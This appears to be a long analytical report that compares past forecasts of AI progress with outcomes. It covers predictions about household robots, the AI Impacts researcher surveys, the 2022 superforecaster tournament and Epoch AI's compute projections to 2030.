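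That guess was close to the date when companies began selling general-purpose home robots, but the robots are not yet dependable. The American company 1X opened pre-orders for its humanoid robot NEO in October 2025. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes an early press trial in which a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled NEO. The robot took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. The first buyers are due to get a robot that does basic chores alone, and they can book a 1X employee to guide it remotely through harder ones.

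Another company, Figure, tested its robots in 30 homes that were new to them. The robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, and an attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that they succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 9% for a version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. Figure's robots have worked more steadily in a factory. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, one moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, but it did the same job throughout, behind safety barriers.

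Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that the average price of a humanoid from the Chinese maker Unitree fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, to about 166,000 yuan (roughly $23,000). The panel expected high costs to keep robots in narrow jobs "for the foreseeable future". That prediction now looks less secure than the panel's doubts about reliability.

### Health, education and work

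The forecast for medical images is roughly right so far. Software such as VideaHealth's assists dentists but does not replace them. In other work, too, AI has taken over individual tasks sooner than whole jobs. Even at OpenAI, agents still complete fewer than half of the research tasks that take its staff a few hours.

In education, the technology is ahead of the forecast. The panel described separate tutoring programs for mathematics, physics or foreign languages, each of which took specialists years to build. A pupil can now ask one chatbot about any of these subjects. Judith Donath of Harvard came closer in the Pew canvassing, predicting that bots would help children with homework and write many of people's messages. She also expected that by 2030 people would consider a bot confidant essential for their psychological well-being, which still seems far from how most people live.

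### Language, programming and mathematics

Progress has been much faster in work that isn't physical. In 2016 the panel expected that by 2030 people would talk to robots and entertainment systems, in conversations "perhaps constrained at the start, but progressively more human-like". ChatGPT could hold a wide-ranging conversation by 2022. In its chapter on work, the panel named radiologists, truck drivers and gardeners among the people AI might affect, but not programmers. AI now often does programmers' work for a day or more at a time.

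Mathematics is the largest surprise. The panel assumed people would concentrate on what machines did less well, "including complex reasoning and creative expression". Ten years later, AI has solved two of the most famous problems in mathematics. The panel was partly right to expect older methods of AI to return as researchers met the limits of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. A deep-learning model produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but the program that checked it comes from the older tradition of formal logic.

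The panel gave one reason for the gap between physical and mental tasks: large sets of training examples are far harder to collect for robots than for other kinds of AI. The internet supplied vast amounts of text and computer code, but no comparable record existed of physical tasks such as folding towels. Physical tasks also demand more reliability. A model can fail at a proof a hundred times and still solve the problem on the next attempt, because a computer can easily reject the failures. A robot that succeeds at chores 56% of the time leaves nearly half of them undone, and some of its mistakes, such as breaking a glass, can't be reversed.

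### What neither study foresaw

The main development both studies missed was a single model that could do many different jobs. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence panel wrote that each application needed years of research and its own careful construction, and that AI did not deliver life-changing products "as a bolt from the blue". ChatGPT's rapid spread came close to that. According to VentureBeat (2018), the Pew report also focused on narrow AI, meaning systems such as Apple's Siri that handle specific tasks.

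A few of the Pew respondents were more open to surprises. Andrew Wyckoff and Karine Perset of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, advised against assuming any upper limit on what AI might do. Gary Arlen, a consultant, foresaw legal disputes over machine learning's use of creative work, and writers, artists and newspapers have since sued AI companies over it. William Dutton of Oxford expected AI to advance more slowly than the hype suggested but to affect society more deeply, a forecast close to Amara's law. His prediction about speed was wrong for language models but roughly right for household robots.

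General-purpose models may also change the forecast for robots. The Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's Astra model, which was not designed to control machines, can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robotic arm and a camera. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself. If that happens, it will show, about two years before 2030, that the Stanford panel was too cautious about robots.

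## The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a 2012–2013 poll in which the median expert gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has since put a similar question to AI researchers four times. The forecast dates hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then became much earlier. In the latest survey, in December 2024, the researchers gave a 50% chance by 2042. But different wordings of the question have produced dates many decades apart, and AI has already passed one of the survey's milestones about 28 years earlier than forecast.

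### Who answered, and what they answered

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading machine-learning venues. In 2016 and 2022 these were the NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and in 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found that researchers from the new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two, so the wider pool probably doesn't explain why the dates forecast in 2023 were so much earlier.

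AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to its 2023 survey, and 15% took part. The response rate in 2016 was somewhat higher, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. AI Impacts did not publish its December 2024 survey until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 replies for that survey, a rate of 10%. The organisers then removed people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents.

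The main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents ignore tasks such as jury service, where being human matters in itself, and assume that science continues without a major disruption. They estimate when such machines will become possible, not when firms will start using them. HLMI is a higher bar than most definitions of AGI because it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people.

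Half the respondents name the number of years until the chance of HLMI reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give the chance that it will exist within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averages the curves. It reports the year in which the average curve reaches 50%, which is not the same as the median of the individual dates. If three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 90%, 40% and 20%, the average is 50% and the reported date is 2047, although two of the three think HLMI will probably come later.

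The table takes its numbers of respondents from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* and its dates from Grace and colleagues and Portfolio. The last column is based on answers to a separate question about when machines could do every occupation.

| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of HLMI | Wait | Even chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 years | 2136 |
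| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 years | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 years | 2098 |

The HLMI date moved by one year in the six years to 2022, then by thirteen in the next fifteen months or so, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Among researchers who had to name a year, the second change was far too large to be explained by sampling error. Between 2016 and 2024 the date moved nineteen years earlier. It would have moved eight years later if AI researchers had always expected HLMI to be the same distance away.

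The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, while the 2022 respondents had put the 10% date at 2029. A straight line from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047 passes through 16% in 2030, so the implied chance of HLMI by 2030 was very roughly one in six. The 2024 answers presumably imply a slightly higher chance. As of December 2026, machines are still far from doing every task, as the household robots show.

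The average forecast hides wide disagreement among respondents. The 2023 survey had nearly four times as many respondents as the 2022 survey, so Grace and colleagues could measure the average more precisely, but they point out that individual forecasts had not converged. The most confident recommendation in AI Impacts' reanalysis of the data, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, is to show readers the range of answers. Some of the disagreement is linked to where researchers studied. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, those who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America.

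### Two framing effects

AI Impacts assigns people at random to the two forms of the question, so the two groups should hold the same opinions on average. Their answers still differ greatly. In 2023, people who named a year for each probability put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040. People who gave a probability for each period put it 34 years away, in 2057. A researcher might say "twenty years" when asked how long until the chance reaches 50%, but "30%" when asked for the chance within twenty years. Even the later date was earlier than the previous year's combined forecast, which was 37 years away, so the wording alone can't account for the shift between the surveys.

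The gap between tasks and occupations is larger. The occupations question asks when machines could do every job better and more cheaply than people. Machines that could do every task could also do every job, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. But it was 75 years later in the 2016 survey, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, gives a median answer of 50 years for even a 10% chance that machines could do all jobs.

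Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. They note that only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues undisturbed. The occupations question also comes after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then one asking for a job likely to be among the last that machines could do. Thinking about specific jobs first may make it harder to believe that machines will soon do everything.

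Researchers' answers about progress in their own areas suggest that the earlier date better reflects what they believe. Grace and colleagues asked them how much of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they began working in it. If an area covered a third of the distance in ten years, the rest would take another twenty at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for all occupations. This projection ignores any acceleration, although 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field and only 17% said the first half. The evidence for the earlier date is only moderate, because reaching human level in one research area is easier than reaching it in all of them.

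The reanalysis recommends, with only moderate confidence, combining the answers on tasks and occupations into one forecast. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi headed a discussion of the 2023 results "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions". A journalist could have reported 2040, 2047, 2057 or 2116 from that survey as the date when researchers expect AI to overtake people.

### The milestones

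In 2023 AI Impacts also asked when 39 specific tasks would become feasible for AI. A task counts as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. Each respondent answered for four tasks, which gave about 250 answers per task. As a group, respondents gave all but six tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years.

The researchers gave AI at least an even chance of being able to do two of the tasks by 2028, and it probably became able to do both early. One was to code an entire payment-processing website from scratch. GPT-6 Astra has a time horizon of about a working week, and the survey's terms would allow a laboratory up to a year to prepare it for this task. The other was to fine-tune a language model, which means adapting an existing model by training it further. OpenAI's agents already do most of the training-run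 monitoring that its staff assign to them.

Figure's home trials showed that robots can't yet fold laundry reliably, but the researchers didn't expect them to until 2033. According to Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, the researchers also expected AI to be able to produce a Top 40 pop song and a *New York Times* bestseller before 2030. Those forecasts are harder to check, because sales depend on marketing and people's attitudes toward AI authors as well as the quality of the work.

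The researchers expected a few tasks to take much longer, among them wiring a house, writing a machine-learning paper, proving publishable theorems and solving a Millennium Prize problem. The forecasts for mathematics have been the least accurate. In the December 2024 survey, the median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem of Millennium Prize rank was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came in September 2026, 21 months after the survey (*Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, 2026). AI Impacts counts a task as feasible if a laboratory could carry it out within a year, so this one may have become feasible even earlier.

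The 2054 date is also odd given the 2042 date for HLMI. The researchers expected machines to do every task better than people twelve years before they expected a machine to solve one of these problems. The two dates don't strictly contradict each other. People solve Millennium problems so rarely that machines could be better mathematicians than people and still need years to solve one. In fact, a machine solved a Millennium problem before HLMI arrived.

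AI research lies somewhere between mathematics and housework. The researchers expected machines to take decades to do the whole job of an AI researcher, although of the four occupations named, this was the only one with an earlier forecast date in 2023 than in 2016. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites Favaro and Clark's comparison of research decisions by people and by Anthropic's models. Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. The forecast of decades now looks too long, but choosing well between options is only part of the job, and nobody has yet shown the forecast to be wrong.

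In the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers gave later dates than before for 15 of 18 tasks from the 2016 list. These revisions show only that opinions changed, so although they look like Amara's law alongside the mathematics forecast, the new dates may have been less accurate than the old ones. AI Impacts kept old tasks on the list whether or not AI could already do them. In October 2023, researchers still gave future dates for writing a good high-school history essay, which GPT-4 could arguably do by then.

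### Objections and replies

As in the Pew canvassing, the people who reply may not be typical, but AI Impacts did more to limit this. It wrote to every author it could reach, described the subject only as the future of AI progress, paid people to take part and sent reminders. It also cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the rate implied for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was only about 10%. A normal response rate does not rule out bias, so differences between groups are more informative. In 2023, people with a first degree from Asia were only 84% as likely to reply as the average researcher, and they expected HLMI earlier. Correcting for this would make the forecast date slightly earlier.

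Critics have mainly suspected that people worried about AI are more likely to respond. Only about 10% of respondents said they had a particular interest in the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had given the subject little or no thought put the median chance of human extinction or a similar disaster at 5%, the same as the whole group. These results answer the criticism well for the risk estimates, but they are little help in judging whether the forecast dates are biased.

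A more serious gap is in the coverage of staff at the leading AI companies, who see the newest models before anyone else. Portfolio reports that they are probably under-represented, because their employers publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. Reminders and payments can't fix this, because they only go to people on the list.

AI researchers also have no record of forecasting HLMI correctly, as Sarma and colleagues stress. Grace and colleagues accept this and describe their respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". AI Impacts replies that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. It recommends treating the dates as rough estimates. That is reasonable, but the researchers' milestone forecasts now provide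 a partial record, and their largest known error was to greatly underestimate progress.

AI Impacts responds to the charge of inconsistency by saying that it found the framing effects by looking for them, and that it still asks each question in several forms so that readers can see the difference. The effects also distort comparisons over time less, because the questions have stayed nearly the same. Almost all the questions in 2022 were the same as in 2016, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), and the later surveys changed little. Since 2022, the forecast dates have moved 18 years earlier for tasks and 66 years earlier for occupations. The direction of the change is therefore much better established than any single date.

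The 2042 figure is also two years old. When the researchers gave it, the best model in METR's tests had a time horizon of about 40 minutes. A newer but much smaller poll took place in October 2026, a few weeks after the Navier–Stokes result. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers when AGI would arrive. About 22% said it already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years, so roughly two thirds expected it by 2031. Just over half of them thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. Cybernews defined AGI as AI that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. This definition leaves out physical work and cost, so the answers are not comparable with the HLMI dates.

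## The 2022 tournament between superforecasters and experts

The researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed know their subject but have no proven skill at forecasting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock helps to run, held a tournament for specialists and superforecasters, people chosen for their accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. Both groups underestimated how much AI would improve over the next three years. The superforecasters underestimated it more, and they gave AGI only a 1% chance of arriving by 2030.

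### How the tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its main subject was the danger to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, who had spent a year or two giving accurate forecasts on short-run questions, such as who would win a foreign election or what the price of gold would be. The rest were experts on at least one of these dangers, and only some of them worked on AI.

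Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes four stages in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024):

1. Each participant made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and they revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, which debated and revised again.
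4. Each team read other teams' forecasts and could update its own.

Participants also had to explain their forecasts, and wrote more than five million words. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers promised prizes for accuracy on the questions about 2024 and 2030, to be paid after those dates. Prizes for accuracy about 2100 would come too late for participants, so the organisers also rewarded persuasive arguments and good guesses about what other participants would say.

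The superforecasters and experts tried to persuade each other, but four months of discussion did not materially move either side, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The format probably made persuasion harder. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, thought that 59 questions spread the debate too thinly. Another participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, said they often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by then. A reader of the same announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual.

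### The forecasts for 2030

The tournament's question about AGI was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had co-written the report on the 2012–2013 poll of experts, would affirm that it existed. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, gives these median probabilities:

| Group | People answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
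| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The 9% median is weak evidence of what AI experts thought, because it is just the third-highest of five answers. The medians also don't show how high some forecasts were. For example, one team's notes include an argument for a 55% chance by 2030.

Making Bostrom the judge avoids an argument about whether AGI has arrived, but forecasters have to guess what he would count as AGI. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The median superforecaster gave this a 13% chance by 2070, which is lower than the median superforecaster's chance in the tournament of Bostrom affirming AGI by 2050. More than twice as many superforecasters answered the later survey, but the difference between the two forecasts suggests that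 they expected Bostrom to accept something well short of full replacement.

Participants also forecast when a single AI model would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test (in which judges try to tell it from a person), answer questions well in many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median date was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. The superforecasters gave about a 5% chance of a model doing all this before 2035.

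Other forecasters already expected much faster progress. On the day the tournament closed, 31 October 2022, the Metaculus median for an easy version of AGI was 2028. In January 2023, the forecasting team Samotsvety gave a 31% chance that AI able to pass a demanding Turing test would exist by 2030. ChatGPT came out between those dates, which may explain part of the difference. The choice of definition probably explains less, since the superforecasters also forecast a far later date for their own Turing-test question.

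### The AI questions settled by mid-2025

The superforecasters' median forecast for the most that anyone would spend on a single AI training run by 2024 was $35 million. But Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* noted in July 2023 that, according to a leak, training GPT-4 had already cost $63 million.

In September 2025 the institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scored the forecasts on the 38 questions whose answers were known by then. Three of the AI questions were about the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU, and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). A fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI did so in July 2025. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting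 tournament?*, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

For a benchmark, the probability is presumably the chance forecasters gave of AI models scoring at least as high as they did. The superforecasters gave Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance, which makes the fair odds about 42 to 1 against it, while the experts' 8.6% makes them about 11 to 1. If someone had bet the same amount on gold with each group at those odds, both groups would have lost, but the superforecasters would have lost about four times as much.

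If the four surprising results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500. The results would then have been about 65 times as likely if the experts' probabilities were right, which would be strong evidence against the superforecasters' forecasts.

The four results were not independent, because better language models raised all the scores together. Suppose that any advance big enough to win Olympiad gold would also have produced the three benchmark scores. Each group's probability for all four results would then equal its probability for gold alone, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. That would reduce the experts' advantage from 65 to 1 to less than 4 to 1. The true ratio is somewhere in between, probably closer to the lower figure. Both groups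 underestimated the speed of AI progress, but this was closer to one large error than four separate ones.

### Climate technology and overall accuracy

By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen produced with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60 million, about 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

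The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI and worse on climate technology. A simple explanation is that the experts expected faster technical change in both fields, which happened to be right only for AI. Their better AI forecasts may come partly from this general optimism as well as from knowledge of AI.

Both sets of forecasts covered two to three years, so Amara's law would predict overestimates in both. The climate forecasts fit the law, but the AI forecasts contradict it. Slow adoption may explain the climate overestimates, because capturing more carbon dioxide requires companies to finance, build and run many machines, whereas a laboratory can raise a benchmark score by training one better model.

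Across all the settled questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering in their own fields. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, whose average score would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants.

Individual forecasters still failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the questions, many of which were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change would presumably have worked badly on the AI benchmarks, but those were only a few of the 38 questions.

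The group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, roughly the distance from the middle of a group to its top sixth. The medians may have been slightly better than predicting no change, but they were no more accurate than extending the trend. Taking a median cancels errors when some people guess too high and others too low, but it can't correct an error that nearly everyone shares, so it offered little protection against underestimating AI.

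### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The organisers had hoped that accuracy on the early questions would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. But the correlations between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero.

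This is partly because people who disagreed about 2100 often agreed about the next few years, so the short-term outcomes often can't show which side is right. In a later project, the institute had 22 people look for short-term questions that might settle their disagreement about AI risk. According to Karger, the worried group put the risk at 25% and the sceptical group at 0.1%, and they expected even the best question to narrow that gap by only about one percentage point by 2030.

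Much of the disagreement seems to be about what would happen after AGI arrived. When the organisers asked superforecasters to assume AGI by 2070, their median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose only from 0.38% to 1%. Very small probabilities are also hard to put into numbers. When the organisers asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, the estimated risk of extinction fell by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute thought the wording probably affected the tournament's participants less, but nobody had tested this.

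### Why skilled forecasters missed

Superforecasters usually start from a base rate, or how often similar things have happened before. This worked well for questions such as how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. For AI, many started from the long record of failed promises. One team wrote that AI experts and enthusiasts had "erred on the side of extreme optimism". McCluskey recalls that many superforecasters took the recent advances for another round of hype, and that sceptics mentioned the internet, which had added less to economic growth than people predicted.

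That record was a reasonable guide to predictions of AGI but a poor guide to benchmark scores, for which the few earlier forecasts had tended to be too low. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for several benchmarks. The forecasters expected the best MATH score in mid-2022 to be 12.7%, but it was 50.3%. At least one participant in the tournament cited this as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

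Few participants seem to have known much about scaling, the practice of improving models by making them larger and training them on more data. McCluskey did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, although he met only a small fraction of the participants. Several teams argued that larger models would not lead to AGI without a fundamental breakthrough. They may still be right about AGI, but that was no reason to expect MATH scores to stop rising.

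Some superforecasters also missed public news. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, found that in the first stage they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%, even though a model called Minerva had just raised the record from 7% to 50%. They may have run out of time, since the result appeared close to the deadline and they raised their forecasts in the final stage.

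The tournament also closed a month before ChatGPT came out. Some of the evidence was already known privately, and one participant declined to forecast MMLU because they had known GPT-4's result many months before the public did. But better forecasts were possible with public information. In July 2022, Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd predicted the best MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023, and both results fell well within their expected ranges. Those forecasts were easier than the tournament's because they looked only one year ahead, and people who choose to publish a forecast may be better informed than most, but they are still evidence that such progress could be foreseen before ChatGPT.

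New evidence did not change many minds either. The institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, two months after the release of GPT-4, and most stood by their forecasts.

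## Extending current trends to 2030: Epoch AI and the International AI Safety Report

Jacob Steinhardt, whose forecasts of the 2023 MATH and MMLU scores held up well, also tried to describe the language models of 2030. *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (Steinhardt, 2023) argued that people usually picture today's best model with a few plausible improvements, so they expect too little when a field is moving fast. Steinhardt instead extended measured rates of improvement to 2030 and adjusted them for likely slowdowns and speed-ups. This method predicted a model that would process words about five times as fast as a person, beat most professional mathematicians at proving well-defined theorems, and do several days' worth of human work before needing correction. Its owner would have enough computing power to get 1.8 million years of human work out of it in about ten weeks. The mathematics forecast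 has come true about four years early, and GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of about a working week roughly matches the forecast about unsupervised work. Steinhardt also cited a Metaculus forecast that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2028, which was three years too late. Physical work seemed harder to predict, and Steinhardt gave only a 40% chance that a general-purpose model could assemble a scale-model Ferrari in 2030.

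Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the growth of AI, later applied the same approach in much more detail in *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025. Google DeepMind, which has a stake in the subject, commissioned the study, but the conclusions are Epoch AI's own.

### Why the forecast starts from training compute

Models tend to improve when developers increase training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. This amount has grown by a factor of about four to five each year since 2010. Extending the trend from 2020 would have predicted the size of the largest training run of 2024 fairly accurately. If compute keeps growing at this rate and models keep improving with it, forecasters can estimate how much compute the largest models of 2030 will take, and from that roughly what they will be able to do.

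Progress also depends on new methods and better data, but Epoch AI argues that the most important inventions, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), helped mainly by letting researchers use more compute effectively. Researchers can also use compute to produce data, for example by having a model attempt thousands of problems, checking the answers with a program, and training the model on the attempts that worked.

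However, training compute only partly predicts a model's ability. It accounts for about 45% of the variation in models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The rest presumably reflects differences in design, data and training methods. Epoch AI accepts that progress could be faster than it predicts if compute turns out not to be the main constraint.

### The projections

These are the main growth rates and where they lead:

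| Quantity | Growth per year | Projection for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest model | 4 to 5 times | about 10^29 operations |
| Cost of training a leading model | 2 to 3 times | billions of dollars, on hardware costing about $200 billion |
| Training data of language models | 2.7 times | more than all public text written by people |
| Total computing power of leading AI chips | 2.3 times | equal to 600 million of Nvidia's H100 chips |
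| Electrical power for the largest training run | 2.1 times | about 10 gigawatts |

The largest computing cluster of 2020 would have needed more than 3,000 years to carry out 10^29 operations. Epoch AI describes 10^29 operations as 1,000 times the compute of the leading models of 2025. Fourfold annual growth over five years gives 4^5 = 1,024, so the 1,000-fold figure matches the lower end of the range of growth rates. Fivefold annual growth would give 5^5 = 3,125, and threefold would give 3^5 = 243.

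The upper end of the range is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's own forecast for chips. In 2025 a leading training run used about 2.5% of the world's leading AI chips. If training compute grows fourfold a year while total chip capacity grows 2.3-fold, the largest run in 2030 will need 2.5% × (4/2.3)^5, or about 40% of all capacity. With fivefold growth it would need about 120%, which is impossible unless training runs become longer. Epoch AI expects their length to level off. Even 40% would be a lot for one developer to obtain, because Epoch AI expects at least half of all capacity to go to running finished models.

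### Why Epoch AI expects no limit to stop the growth before 2030

Epoch AI considers money the biggest uncertainty. Two hundred billion dollars is close to 1% of America's output in 2025, and investors will pay that much only if they expect AI to earn it back. The revenue of the leading AI companies had been growing two- to threefold a year, and at that rate it would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. Spending plans already supported the trend until about 2028. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD (Hobbs, Docherty et al., 2026), cites a projection that the five American companies that invest most would spend $736 billion in 2025 and 2026. A recession, a war, strict regulation or a few disappointing models could still end the growth.

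Developers may run out of text to train on before they run out of money. People have written between 10^14 and 10^15 tokens (words or pieces of words) of public text, and the largest training runs could use all of it before 2027. Images, sound and video might increase the supply about tenfold, if training on them improves models as much as text does. Data that models generate look more promising. To train its R1 model to reason, the Chinese company DeepSeek used tens of millions of tokens of problems supplied by people, and the model generated trillions of tokens while solving them. This method, like other reinforcement learning, works best where a computer can check the answers.

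Epoch AI is less worried about chip production. Most of the past growth in training compute came from using more chips at once, and companies were already building clusters larger than the 100,000-chip clusters of 2025. Chips could also become at least 50 times more energy-efficient before reaching theoretical limits.

Power is the most serious physical obstacle to the growth Epoch AI forecasts. A 10-gigawatt training run would use more power than almost any single power station can supply. Companies can draw on several local grids by training a model across several data centres, as Google has already done. They can also build their own gas plants, or solar farms with batteries. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that power will begin to limit the growth of training runs around 2030, when the forecast ends, and that other constraints will follow at about the same time or later.

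### Electricity

Epoch AI gives two figures for AI's share of the world's electricity in 2030. The lower one, 1.2% or roughly 315 terawatt-hours (TWh), corresponds to growth of about 1.6 times a year. The higher one, 2.4% or 640 TWh, assumes that AI's consumption doubles every year from 10 TWh in 2023. But at that rate consumption would reach 640 TWh in 2029 and 1,280 TWh in 2030, so even the higher figure seems too low by one doubling.

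The same confusion affects the emissions estimate. Epoch AI puts AI's share of global carbon emissions in 2030 at 0.3% if its electricity is as carbon-intensive as the average grid's. That figure fits the lower electricity estimate. If AI used 640 TWh, its share would be about 0.7%.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) published a newer projection in November 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), the IEA expects all data centres to use 1,000 TWh in 2030, with AI facilities causing about three quarters of the increase. Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026) puts the 2025 total at about 485 TWh. AI facilities would therefore use roughly 385 TWh more in 2030 than in 2025. That increase alone exceeds Epoch AI's lower figure for AI's total consumption, but it is much slower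 growth than doubling every year.

The IEA is also more worried about bottlenecks. It reports delays in connecting data centres to the grid and shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging (the step that joins chips into working units). Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can now support, and the IEA expects that companies will not build all of them.

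Training the largest model would use only a small part of the total. A 10-gigawatt run lasting two months, about the usual length now, would use about 15 TWh. Delivering 10 gigawatts to one company at once is difficult, so local grid delays matter more to Epoch AI's compute forecast than the world's total electricity supply does.

### What Epoch AI expects models to do

To forecast abilities, Epoch AI fitted a curve for each benchmark to the best score at each date. The curve is S-shaped, so it rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off near a perfect score. It depends only on time, so the forecast relies on compute continuing to grow as before.

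| Field | Benchmark | When the trend reaches the top |
|---|---|---|
| Software | SWE-bench Verified: repairing faults in real programs | 2026 |
| Software | RE-Bench: AI research engineering tasks of about eight hours | 2027 |
| Mathematics | FrontierMath: very hard questions with answers a computer can check | as early as 2027 |
| Molecular biology | PoseBusters: predicting how small molecules attach to proteins | within a few years |
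| Molecular biology | ProtocolQA: open questions about laboratory procedures | by 2030, with wide uncertainty |

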